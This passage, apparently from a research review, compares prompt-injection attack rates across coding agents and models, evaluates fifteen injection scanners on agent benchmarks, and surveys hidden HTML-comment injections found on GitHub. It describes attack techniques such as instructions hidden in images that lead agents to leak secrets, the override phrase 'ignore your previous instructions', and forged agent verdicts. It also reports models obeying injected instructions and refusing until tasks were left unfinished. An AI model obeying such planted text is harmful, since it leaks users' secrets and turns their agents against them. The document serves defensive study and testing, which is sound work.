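It is harder to say what OpenCode did differently. Its agent raised fewer alerts than Codex's, so it wasn't stopping attacks by openly identifying more of them. It may have done less of the work that sets off the planted code. One table in *Beyond the Payload* fits that explanation, with a task completion rate of 20.6% for OpenCode and 36.8% for Codex using the same model. But another table gives 64.3% for the same Codex runs, and Claude Code is listed as completing none of its 610 tasks, which looks more like a scoring fault than a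 real result. The completion figures are therefore too unreliable to show whether OpenCode stopped attacks by doing less work.

The type of task mattered even more than the tool. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, attacks on test runs succeeded ten times as often as attacks on bug fixes. Alerts were more common during project setup (30.9%) than during test runs (8.2%). The team suggests this is because agents inspect configuration files but treat test files as something to run.

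The team also recorded whether the agent had read the poisoned file, which CodeIPI doesn't check. The agent read it in 86.4% of setup runs and 72.3% of test runs. When it did, attacks succeeded in 26.4% of setup runs and 51.3% of test runs, so differences in exposure don't explain why attacks succeeded more often in test runs.

The same figures imply that in 23 of the 119 successful attacks on these two tasks, the agent never read the file, so the model had no chance to resist. A scanner that checks only the text entering the model's context could not have caught these attacks either.

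### How much the wording matters

Changing the user's wording moved attack success by up to about seven points in Codex and much less in the other two tools:

| Wording | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.2% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Chatty and vague | 20.6% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Terse | 19.4% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
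| Vague with typos | 26.2% | 25.6% | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Each percentage comes from 151 to 161 runs. The best and worst wordings differ by four successful attacks in OpenCode and by three in Claude Code. Neither difference is evidence that wording matters in those tools.

The full experiment with GPT-5.4 in Codex has about 480 runs per wording, so it can detect smaller effects. In a regression that adjusts for the task and the extra guidance, the odds of a successful attack (successes divided by failures) were 0.71 times as high for terse requests as for plain ones (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). The ratio was 0.74 for chatty requests (0.54 to 1.01) and 1.04 for requests with typos, so typos had no detectable effect.

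Even the result for terse requests is borderline. Its p-value is 0.036, so a difference at least this large would occur 3.6% of the time if wording had no effect. With three wordings compared against the plain one, a common correction for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the result does not meet.

In the pilot reported in *Beyond the Payload*, terse requests lowered attack success by 10.6 points and requests with typos raised it by 7.3. In the full experiment, the differences shrank to 5.3 and 0.7 points. Some shrinkage is normal because the team picked these styles for having the most extreme of fifteen noisy pilot results, and such results are extreme partly by luck.

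The published counts, added together, show that terse wording reduced successful attacks only when the job was to set up the project. In those runs, attacks succeeded in 16 of 120 with terse requests and 35 of 122 with plain ones. For bug fixes and new features combined, the counts were 32 of 239 and 28 of 239. One likely reason is that these requests always included the full text of the bug report or feature request, so only the sentence introducing it changed. This pattern emerged only after the results were in, so it needs a fresh test.

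The team offers two incompatible explanations for why terse requests were safer. One is that an underspecified request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the poisoned file, and the other is that it makes the agent do less. In a case study, a plain request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, while a terse one led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, and the agent stopped before it reached the malicious code. The slightly lower alert rate for terse requests (10.6%, compared with 12.7% for plain ones) fits the second explanation better.

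Adding security rules to the skill files raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8% but barely changed attack success, which was 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% with no guidance. The team attributes this to warnings that often came too late to stop the code from running. A scanner's detection rate can be misleading for the same reason if the scanner flags an attack after the agent has acted.

### Ghostcommit: one model, opposite results

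Ghostcommit is a clearer case of prompt injection, because it works only if the model follows written instructions. The ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published it on July 11, 2026. The attacker hides the instructions in an image and refers to it in a configuration file, as Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains. When a developer later asks the agent for unrelated work, the agent copies the project's secrets into the new code in disguised form, according to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026).

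The group tested eleven combinations of coding tool and model. A news item by Hyrax (2026) names nine of them:

| Coding tool | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | Leaked secrets |
| Antigravity | Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Leaked secrets |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Refused |

Sonnet leaked the secrets in two tools and refused in the third. Ten runs of each combination would be enough to rule out luck if one leaked every time and another never did, because the 95% Wilson intervals would be 72% to 100% and 0% to 28%. The refusals in Claude Code were explicit, so the agent had not simply overlooked the planted instructions.

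The test results don't quite support the conclusion in NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* that the tools' security boundaries matter more than the models' alignment. Among the nine named combinations, only Sonnet appears in both a tool that leaked and one that refused, and all of the tests used one attack. An explicit refusal also looks more like the model's own decision than the effect of a boundary around it. Claude Code may have influenced that decision by presenting the project's files differently or giving the model different standing instructions, but the published results don't identify the cause.

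### When the safer pair does less

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, built a system that generates attacks together with the files, web pages and applications needed to run them. Their benchmark includes 30 ordinary indirect injections, on which they tested two coding agents:

| Coding tool and model | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 23.3% (7 of 30) | 70.0% (21 of 30) |
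| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% (5 of 30) | 36.7% (11 of 30) |

Claude Code looks safer, but only by two attacks, which is well within the noise. The ten-task difference in utility is much harder to attribute to chance.

A user wants the task done and the attack stopped. Li and colleagues score the two separately, so a run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack, and the totals don't show how often that happened. Codex still had more runs that were both safe and useful than Claude Code did. Even if all seven successful attacks on Codex happened in runs that also completed the task, 14 of its runs were both, while Claude Code completed only 11 tasks in total.

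Low attack success can come from inaction, as with CodeIPI's weaker models, but it may have another explanation here. Li and colleagues measured utility only under attack, with no clean controls, so nobody can tell whether Claude Code was bad at these tasks, was disrupted by the injections, or stopped because it had noticed them.

In another part of the benchmark, Claude Code resisted attacks better than Codex, by a margin too large to be explained by its completing fewer tasks. Sixty attacks tried to make the agent write malicious instructions into its own configuration file or install a malicious skill. They succeeded 65.0% of the time against Codex and 26.7% against Claude Code, while utility was similar, at 61.7% for Codex and 56.7% for Claude Code. The two tools also ran different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the model.

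Li and colleagues ran the same models in several personal-assistant agents, which does separate them. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant, while ZeroClaw and SeClaw put more emphasis on security. Each cell below gives attack success and then utility, for 150 attempts to plant lasting instructions or skills:

| Model | OpenClaw | ZeroClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.7% / 76.0% | 11.3% / 57.3% | 9.3% / 39.3% |
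| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% / 76.0% | 18.7% / 75.3% | 6.0% / 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% / 82.7% | 12.0% / 78.7% | 16.7% / 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% / 79.3% | 63.3% / 77.3% | 20.0% / 56.0% |

With Sonnet 4.5, switching from OpenClaw to ZeroClaw cut attack success by 43 points with almost no loss of utility. SeClaw cut it further, but the agent then completed only half of its tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, switching from OpenClaw to ZeroClaw cut attack success by only 18 points, so the protection a tool adds depends on the model.

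The way Li and colleagues selected their attacks exaggerates some of these differences. They tried candidate attacks on OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro and kept those that worked, and that pair has the highest attack success in the table. The percentages therefore do not show how often attacks succeed in general, and OpenClaw probably looks worse compared with the other tools than it would with independently chosen attacks.

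### What to hold fixed when adding a scanner

"The model's resistance" is shorthand for how often a model resists in a specific tool, with specific permissions and a specific user request. Of these factors, permissions have the least evidence here, because CIPR let its agents run everything without asking for permission.

A useless scanner can look effective if the baseline comes from a different coding tool. Suppose a team takes the 22.6% attack success rate of GPT-5.4 in Codex as its baseline, then tests a scanner with GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. Even if the scanner never flags anything, attack success will be about 7.7%, and the scanner will appear to have prevented two thirds of the attacks.

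To avoid this, testers need to run the same attacks with and without the scanner and change nothing else. The model and coding tool versions, system prompt, configuration files, permissions, and limits on time and spending should all stay the same. So should the project, the planted text, the scoring method, and the exact wording of the user's request. If the tool has its own safety classifier, as Claude Code's auto mode does, it should be on in both conditions or off in both, and the results should state which.

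An agent can behave differently on identical runs, so each attack needs several runs in each condition. CIPR ran each instance only once. This is reasonable for estimating averages over many projects, but it can't show how often a single result would change by chance. Testers should also compare utility in the two conditions, on both clean and attacked tasks.

A careful comparison in one setup measures the scanner's benefit only for that setup. A scanner that prevents many attacks in Codex may prevent few in OpenCode if the model already resists most of them there, so a team that plans to use the scanner in both tools should repeat the comparison in each, with several wordings of the user's request.

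## Fifteen scanners tested on the text agents actually receive

A scanner's verdicts can be tested using only the text an agent would have received, which avoids the many agent runs needed to repeat every attack with and without a scanner in every coding tool. In October 2026, Liu collected such text from two agent benchmarks without running a language model, then gave it to fifteen downloadable scanners and two general-purpose models acting as judges. The results describe only the scanners, because the test included no agent that could obey or resist the attacks.

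Teams usually choose a scanner by its score on a public benchmark. Liu found that these scores mostly don't predict how a scanner will perform inside an agent.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking applications, and each task comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, included these sequences to help testers place injections where an agent will actually read them. Liu used them to produce labelled test data:

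1. Run each task's correct calls in the normal environment, where nobody has planted anything, and save every output exactly as the agent would receive it. This gave 339 outputs, all harmless by construction.
2. Put an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one, such as the description of a calendar event.
3. Run the same calls again.
4. Compare each output with the one from the clean run. If they differ, label the new output as injected. If they are identical, label it as harmless.

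The two runs use no language model, because a model might choose different calls the second time. Both runs make the same calls in the same order, so only the planted text can change an output, and nobody has to read the outputs to judge which ones contain an injection. Three attack wordings gave 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

Liu first tried to label the outputs by searching them for the attack text, but this failed because AgentDojo converts tool outputs to YAML, a text format for structured data. The conversion rearranges the line breaks in long passages and adds escape characters, so a model can still read the attack but the text no longer matches the original string. One of the three attack wordings runs over several lines, and the search labelled every output containing it as harmless. Even if the search had got everything else right, a perfect scanner would have appeared to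 raise false alarms on 144 of 729 supposedly harmless outputs, or 20%.

The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its tools return JSON, another structured format. Replaying its 675 tasks produced 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench does not designate places for attacks, so Liu put them in product names, which an outsider could plausibly control because marketplace sellers write them. Inserting 62 attacks from InjecAgent, a separate collection, produced 584 injected outputs.

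For comparison, Liu also ran the scanners on BIPIA, an older benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

To compare scanners at the same false-alarm rate, a tester runs each one on the harmless texts and sets its threshold so that only 1% of those texts score above it. The tester then counts how many injected texts score above that threshold. Each scanner gets its own threshold, so giving every text a high score is no advantage.

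At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard, a small classifier, flagged 73.1% of the injected AgentDojo outputs and 20.0% of the harmless ones. It classified about 77% of the outputs correctly, but an agent that loses a fifth of its harmless inputs is not much use. When the threshold was raised until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, detection fell to 2.1%. Many harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks, including a message confirming a password update, which scored 1.00.

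Much of the 73.1% had nothing to do with the attacks. Of the 339 outputs, 144 have a place for planted text. With no injections present, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of all 339 outputs and 20.0% of the 195 that have no such place, so it must have flagged 61 of the 144, or 42%. By the same calculation, another scanner, ProtectAI v2, flagged 44% of the 144 without injections, compared with 59% with them.

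*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing at a fixed, low false-alarm rate because the default threshold treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, although attacks are rare. It also shows that the scanner with the higher AUROC can be the wrong choice. In its tests, Meta's first Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765) but detected fewer attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate (12.8% versus 20.4%).

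Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high. Jacob and colleagues' scanner detected 94.8% of attacks at that rate but 65.3% at 0.1%. Liu's AgentDojo data has too few distinct harmless texts to test the 0.1% limit. Its 585 harmless outputs are the same 195 texts counted once for each attack wording, so flagging one text gives a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, and flagging two gives just over 1%. The threshold therefore depends on the one or two harmless texts with the highest scores, which makes some results unstable. One judge's detection rate of 55.3%, for example, has a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2%.

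Both studies also set their thresholds on the same data they used for the final scores. A team has to choose its threshold before it sees the real traffic, so it should expect somewhat worse results. Jacob and colleagues say they should have used separate data.

Published scores rarely allow this kind of comparison. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report, collected competitors' published results, which included F1 and detection rates most often and false-alarm rates least often. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared scanners on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective. PIGuard ranked first among the tested models, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*. On emails, it had an F1 of 0.86, a detection rate of 96% and a precision of 0.79. With equal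 numbers of injected and harmless texts, this means it flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

Mozilla.ai's test was also flawed because the attacks were inside emails and tables, while the harmless texts were prompts from an unrelated dataset. A scanner could do well by distinguishing emails and tables from prompts, without recognising any attack.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such shortcuts can help. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets, many of which were entirely harmless or entirely malicious. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier correctly identified a text's source dataset 96.6%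 of the time.

### A different winner on each benchmark

These are the detection rates at 1% false alarms for seven of the fifteen scanners:

| Scanner | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
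| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor and Sheltron swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks, while Horizon-Labs led both. Developers' own figures don't show this variation. Sheltron's model card, for example, lists an F1 of 0.99 on its internal test and 0.96 on a mixture of public datasets.

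Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of scanners, whether the same one ranks higher on both benchmarks. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order, −1 if every pair reverses, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmarks compared | Correlation of detection rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | 0.17 |
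| BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.28 means about 64% of pairs of scanners keep their order, compared with 50% by chance. With only fifteen scanners, the test could easily miss a modest relationship, so rankings may sometimes carry over, but these results show that a team can't rely on that.

False-alarm rates were much more consistent. At the default thresholds, the correlation between rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67 (p = 0.001), so about five in six pairs of scanners ranked in the same order on both. But false-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to rates on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, yet 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs.

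Changing the attack's wording within AgentDojo made far less difference than changing the benchmark. Liu repeated the test with five other wordings. Horizon-Labs rose from 82.2% to 87.9%, Prismor from 72.2% to 79.4%, and PIGuard from 2.1% to 7.9%. Two of the five wordings were variants of one in the original test, so this was not a hard test of new attacks.

AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, with phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions". The direct injections in the two prompt collections used to train Prismor look similar. The attacks in τ-bench and BIPIA are less conspicuous, and Prismor missed most of them. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, similarly reports that some scanners detected explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed when an attack contained none.

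Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. Some BIPIA attacks contain instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard detected 93% of these, the next best scanner detected 39%, and none of the others Liu compared detected more than 20%. AgentDojo's attacks all contain instructions to take an action such as sending money, so a scanner could score high there and still miss instructions to do harmless tasks.

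The two judges saw the user's request, but this did not put them ahead of the other scanners. Qwen2.5-7B detected 57.4% of attacks on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, while Llama 3.1 8B detected 55.3% and 78.3%. These results are decent for general-purpose models, but Horizon-Labs, with 308 million parameters, did better on both benchmarks. Part of the problem may be that Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions or tasks, and used only one wording. The Qwen judge detected 61% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question.

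### From flagged texts to blocked tasks

A user experiences false alarms as tasks that fail. If a scanner flags a share *f* of harmless texts, a task involves *k* of them, and the false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one interrupts the task is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

AgentDojo's 339 outputs come from 97 tasks, so *k* averages about 3.5. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, and the formula predicts that it would block 71% of tasks. Liu counted 69.1%. The prediction is not always so close:

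| Scanner | Benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| Sheltron | AgentDojo | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| Prismor | τ-bench | 46.2% | 76% | 67.7% |
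| ProtectAI v2 | τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |

The formula usually overestimates because false alarms are not independent. A scanner that tends to flag a certain kind of output may flag several in one task, but the task can fail only once. Tasks also differ in length, and using the average length raises the prediction. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocked far fewer tasks, because its false alarms fell in the same tasks more often. By contrast, ProtectAI v1 raised twelve false alarms in twelve different tasks, so each one blocked a different task.

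Long tasks require much lower false-alarm rates. To block no more than 5% of tasks with 40 harmless outputs, a scanner could flag only about 0.13% of those outputs. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but the 95% Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 1.1%. It flagged 0.7% of the τ-bench outputs and blocked 1.6% of the benchmark's short tasks. At the same rate per output, a task with 40 outputs would have about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

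Liu counts a task as blocked if the scanner flags any of the task's outputs. This is right if the system then stops and asks a person. If the system only drops the flagged output, a capable agent might still finish the task.

Replaying a stored solution can also underestimate how much an agent reads, since a real agent may open the wrong file or repeat a search. The agent may also take a different correct route and receive text that the replay never produced. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) tested 32 modified tasks in which the primary route was disabled or renamed. The stored solution failed in all 32, although each task could still be completed another way.

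### What the scanners had seen in training

PIGuard's 95.1% on BIPIA has a simple explanation. The scanner first appeared under the name InjecGuard, which its developers changed because of licensing issues, according to the model page for *PIGuard*. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, list 558 harmless and 558 injected BIPIA texts among its training data. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not Zhuowen Liu, who ran the fifteen-scanner study.)

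Zhuowen Liu found the same 1,116 texts in the published training data and searched it for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and clean texts, ignoring case and spacing. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half.

PIGuard was trained on one half of the BIPIA attacks and tested on the other, which is standard practice. It scored 95.1% on the test half and 97.9% on both halves together. The two halves come from the same source, and their attacks sit in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. The training data also contained 31% of the clean emails. The 95.1% shows that PIGuard can find new BIPIA attacks in the kinds of text it was trained on.

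In a second overlap, PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but in short prompts rather than tool outputs. The τ-bench test placed all 62 in product names inside JSON. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine, so training on the attack text gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

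If the attacks were spread evenly, only about 85 outputs contained unseen attacks, with nine different wordings among them. A comparison this small could have missed a benefit of several percentage points, but it does rule out the large advantage expected if PIGuard had memorised the attacks and could recognise them anywhere.

Horizon-Labs is the only other scanner with enough public training data to check. Its training set includes five public datasets with instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched those datasets and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo attack wordings or InjecAgent instructions. Yet Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. From these two cases, Liu concludes that a scanner works on texts whose form resembles its training data, and that having trained on the particular attacks matters much less.

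Results from other scanners make it less clear that training on agent inputs explains Horizon-Labs' performance. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it detected only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks. The model cards for Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 scanners don't mention such training, yet both scanners detected more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms. Horizon-Labs also differs from its competitors in ways other than training data. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same attacks, placed in short prompts for one copy and in tool outputs for the other.

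A search for exact copies also finds only part of the overlap between training and test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its scanner's training data overlapped with 27.1% of a Russian test set. For an English test set translated from the same material, the search found only 0.07%, because it can't match a text with its translation. *Gate AI* adds that BIPIA and similar public datasets are almost certainly in the data used to train the underlying language models, which scanner developers can't easily check. The Llama judge is less likely to have been trained on AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo came out.

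### How file format changes false alarms

Some false alarms come from the format of a text. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup for tables, badges and links. Many AgentDojo outputs put a label, such as "sender" or "date", before each value. Removing these labels cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate on the AgentDojo test from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold, while detection barely changed, from 73.1% to 74.3%.

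Sheltron takes a marker for the source of each text. With the general marker "other", it flagged 28.6% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 85.6% of those from τ-bench. Marking the same texts as tool results cut these shares to 10.6% and 4.4%. A team could easily choose the wrong marker and blame the scanner for the extra false alarms.

Sheltron can also accept the user's request as separate trusted text, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. Adding the request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, false alarms at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

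Cleaning up the format helps a team that uses the default threshold, but it doesn't make a weak scanner good at detecting attacks. Without the YAML labels, PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. At the same false-alarm rate, Sheltron detected 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks with the correct marker and 30.3% with the general one. False alarms can fall at a fixed threshold simply because the scanner gives all text lower scores, including attacks.

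### What a test without a model leaves open

Both agent benchmarks use simulated tools with tidy outputs. Real agents also read long web pages, error logs and source code, and the percentages will differ for those because format alone can change the false-alarm rate several-fold. Liu also chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, and other scanners might have done better if the attacks had been in product reviews or messages from sellers. Liu did not test closed commercial scanners, so the results don't show whether paying for one would help.

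All the attacks were static, and an attacker who adapts to a scanner would lower its detection rate. Debenedetti and colleagues consider fixed attack sets inadequate for measuring robustness, and designed AgentDojo to let others add new attacks.

The study also doesn't show whether the attacks that a scanner missed would have worked. In the original AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents of 2024, so most of the missed attacks might have done no harm.

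Suppose a model would follow 22 of the 432 injected AgentDojo outputs, or about 5%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Horizon-Labs flagged about 355 of the outputs and missed 77. The flagged outputs could include all 22 that the model would follow, or none of them, so the scanner could have prevented anywhere from zero to 22 successful attacks. PIGuard flagged only nine outputs, so it could have prevented at most nine.

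## False alarms on real developer text

The harmless outputs in AgentDojo and τ-bench are mostly records, such as calendar events and customer orders, but coding agents read text that is easier to mistake for an attack. Security reports quote malicious prompts, READMEs list commands to run, and some projects include instructions for their own AI agents in the same places an attacker would use.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how much of this text is on GitHub and how much of it is hostile. They collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests that people and bots opened from June to September 2026. They added about 48 million other items, including comments, from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity.

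### Hidden instructions on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of this text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English, such as "return exactly", 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of scanners and similar filters.

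The main search ignored wording and looked for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but most agents receive. After a filter removed routine markers left by bots, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still had hidden text. Two language models picked out possible instructions to AI agents, and a program discarded text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. People then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items and confirmed 2,281:

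| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims a task so that other agents skip it |
| Steer what an AI writes | 374 (16%) | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restrict or expose agents | 345 (15%) | A rule that agents must not edit the section for humans |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | A fake update that asks a labelling agent for secrets |

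Wording alone often can't separate these groups. A project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring the agent, while an outsider who writes the same sentence may be attacking it. Nakibly and Babo therefore call a text an attack if it is meant to turn another party's agent against that party.

The second language model often got this wrong, although it was given the repository's name and a rough indication of who the author was. It labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with only 32. Of the rest, 101 were projects coordinating their own agents, and 830 were not valid findings (for example, notes to human readers). The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the model had put in another group. A typical scanner receives only the text, so it has less information than this model had.

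A scanner that flags one sentence in a template will raise the same false alarm on every pull request that includes that sentence. Of the 13,141 items that the second model kept, 7,890 contained only template text.

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal an agent's secrets, 16 to use the agent for the attacker's benefit, and eight to forge its verdict, for example to get an issue past a security check. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project runs. Thirty-four of the 43 were still online on November 10, 2026, with their hidden text intact.

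The study records what people posted, so it doesn't show whether any of these attacks succeeded in practice. In a separate incident on February 17, 2026, an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline was online for about eight hours and silently installed another package on users' machines, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. A researcher had earlier discovered that prompt injection could expose the project's authentication tokens, though The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who was behind the release. The weakness was in how an agent handled issue titles, which are visible, so the GitHub study would not have counted an attack there. Its 43 attacks are therefore a lower bound.

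### Replaying the 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving each one to five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack was aimed at, such as a triage agent or a code reviewer, and had four simulated tools. It responded once to the original text and once to the same text without HTML comments.

| Model | Complied | Flagged the injection | Gave no answer | Gave no answer, comments removed |
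|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 95% Wilson interval for zero successes in 43 attempts runs from 0% to 8%, so the four resistant models may still have some weakness to attacks like these. The interval for Luna's 19% is 10% to 33%. The test also used only one response per attack, so it scored multi-step attacks on their first step alone.

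Luna was also the first model to screen the GitHub data, and it flagged all 43 attacks later used in the replay as possible injections. But when it played the targeted agent in the replay, it obeyed eight of them, seven as a triage agent.

The three Claude models resisted in different ways. Sonnet either pointed out the injection or gave no answer in 40 of 43 runs. Haiku usually ignored the injection without comment. Opus gave no answer in about half the runs and never mentioned an injection in the others, so nobody would have learned about the attack from its responses. As in CodeIPI, a refusal stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. The study doesn't establish whether the model itself declined or the provider's filter cut off the response, so attributing all of these refusals to inherent resistance would be risky.

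With the hidden comments removed, Sonnet still gave no answer on four items and Opus on six, apparently because of the visible content. These are false alarms by the agent itself, and a tester who looked only at the attacked runs would have counted them as resistance. They don't show how often the models refuse ordinary issues, because the visible text came from items that attackers had written.

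### What removing the comments costs

Removing HTML comments cut Luna's compliance from eight attacks to zero, but the scoring guaranteed that result. An action counted as compliance only if the same model did not take it when the comments were missing. This rule sensibly excludes actions that the legitimate task explains, but the zero is therefore not independent evidence for the filter. The better argument for the filter is that a model can't obey instructions it doesn't receive.

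The Claude models' compliance was zero with or without the comments, so removing the comments could not lower it. Removing them still helped by reducing refusals from 22 to 6 for Opus and from 16 to 4 for Sonnet. When a model already resists attacks, a filter's benefit may show up in the number of completed tasks rather than in the attack success rate.

GitHub uses this kind of filter for its Copilot cloud agent, and its documentation gives HTML comments as an example of text the agent does not receive. But in the attack that Techzine reported in April 2026, an HTML comment reached Copilot. GitHub may have added the filter later, or the attack may have taken a route the filter didn't cover.

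The filter also removes every legitimate hidden instruction. Excluding template text, the study found 2,238 hidden texts for AI agents that were not attacks, or about 52 for each attack. Without these texts, agents that coordinate through hidden comments could start work that another agent has already claimed, and a contributor's agent would miss the rule against editing the human section.

Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that an agent receives hidden text from a project's members and bots but not from outsiders. Copilot's cloud agent already ignores comments from people who can't change the repository. This kind of filter doesn't depend on wording, so it avoids most of the false alarms described above. It would not stop an attack by a project's own members, such as a README that targets visitors' agents.

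### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Scanners that do judge wording need tests with harmless text that resembles an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three scanners on 27,093 prompts and compared them with four that anyone can download. Besides an ordinary test set from the same sources as the training data, they used several harder ones:

- *Harmless lookalikes* are 1,472 prompts that discuss subjects such as security or system prompts without attacking anything. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of chat prompts and instructions, and Shire and Kim wrote the other 600 to provoke false alarms.
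- *Disguised attacks* are 405 injections with swapped, lookalike or invisible characters.
- *Shifted domains* are 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming texts, half of them attacks.
- *Changed formats* are 1,998 prompts inside JSON, buried in other text or preceded by an official-looking line.

Shire and Kim fixed each scanner's threshold before running the harder tests. They left the downloaded scanners at their default settings. For the three scanners they trained, they report most results at a threshold of 0.5 and also tried the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of 3,989 prompts. This avoids a weakness in the studies by Liu and by Jacob and colleagues, who set thresholds using their test data.

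These are the results at a threshold of 0.5 or the scanner's default. The first three scanners are the ones Shire and Kim trained:

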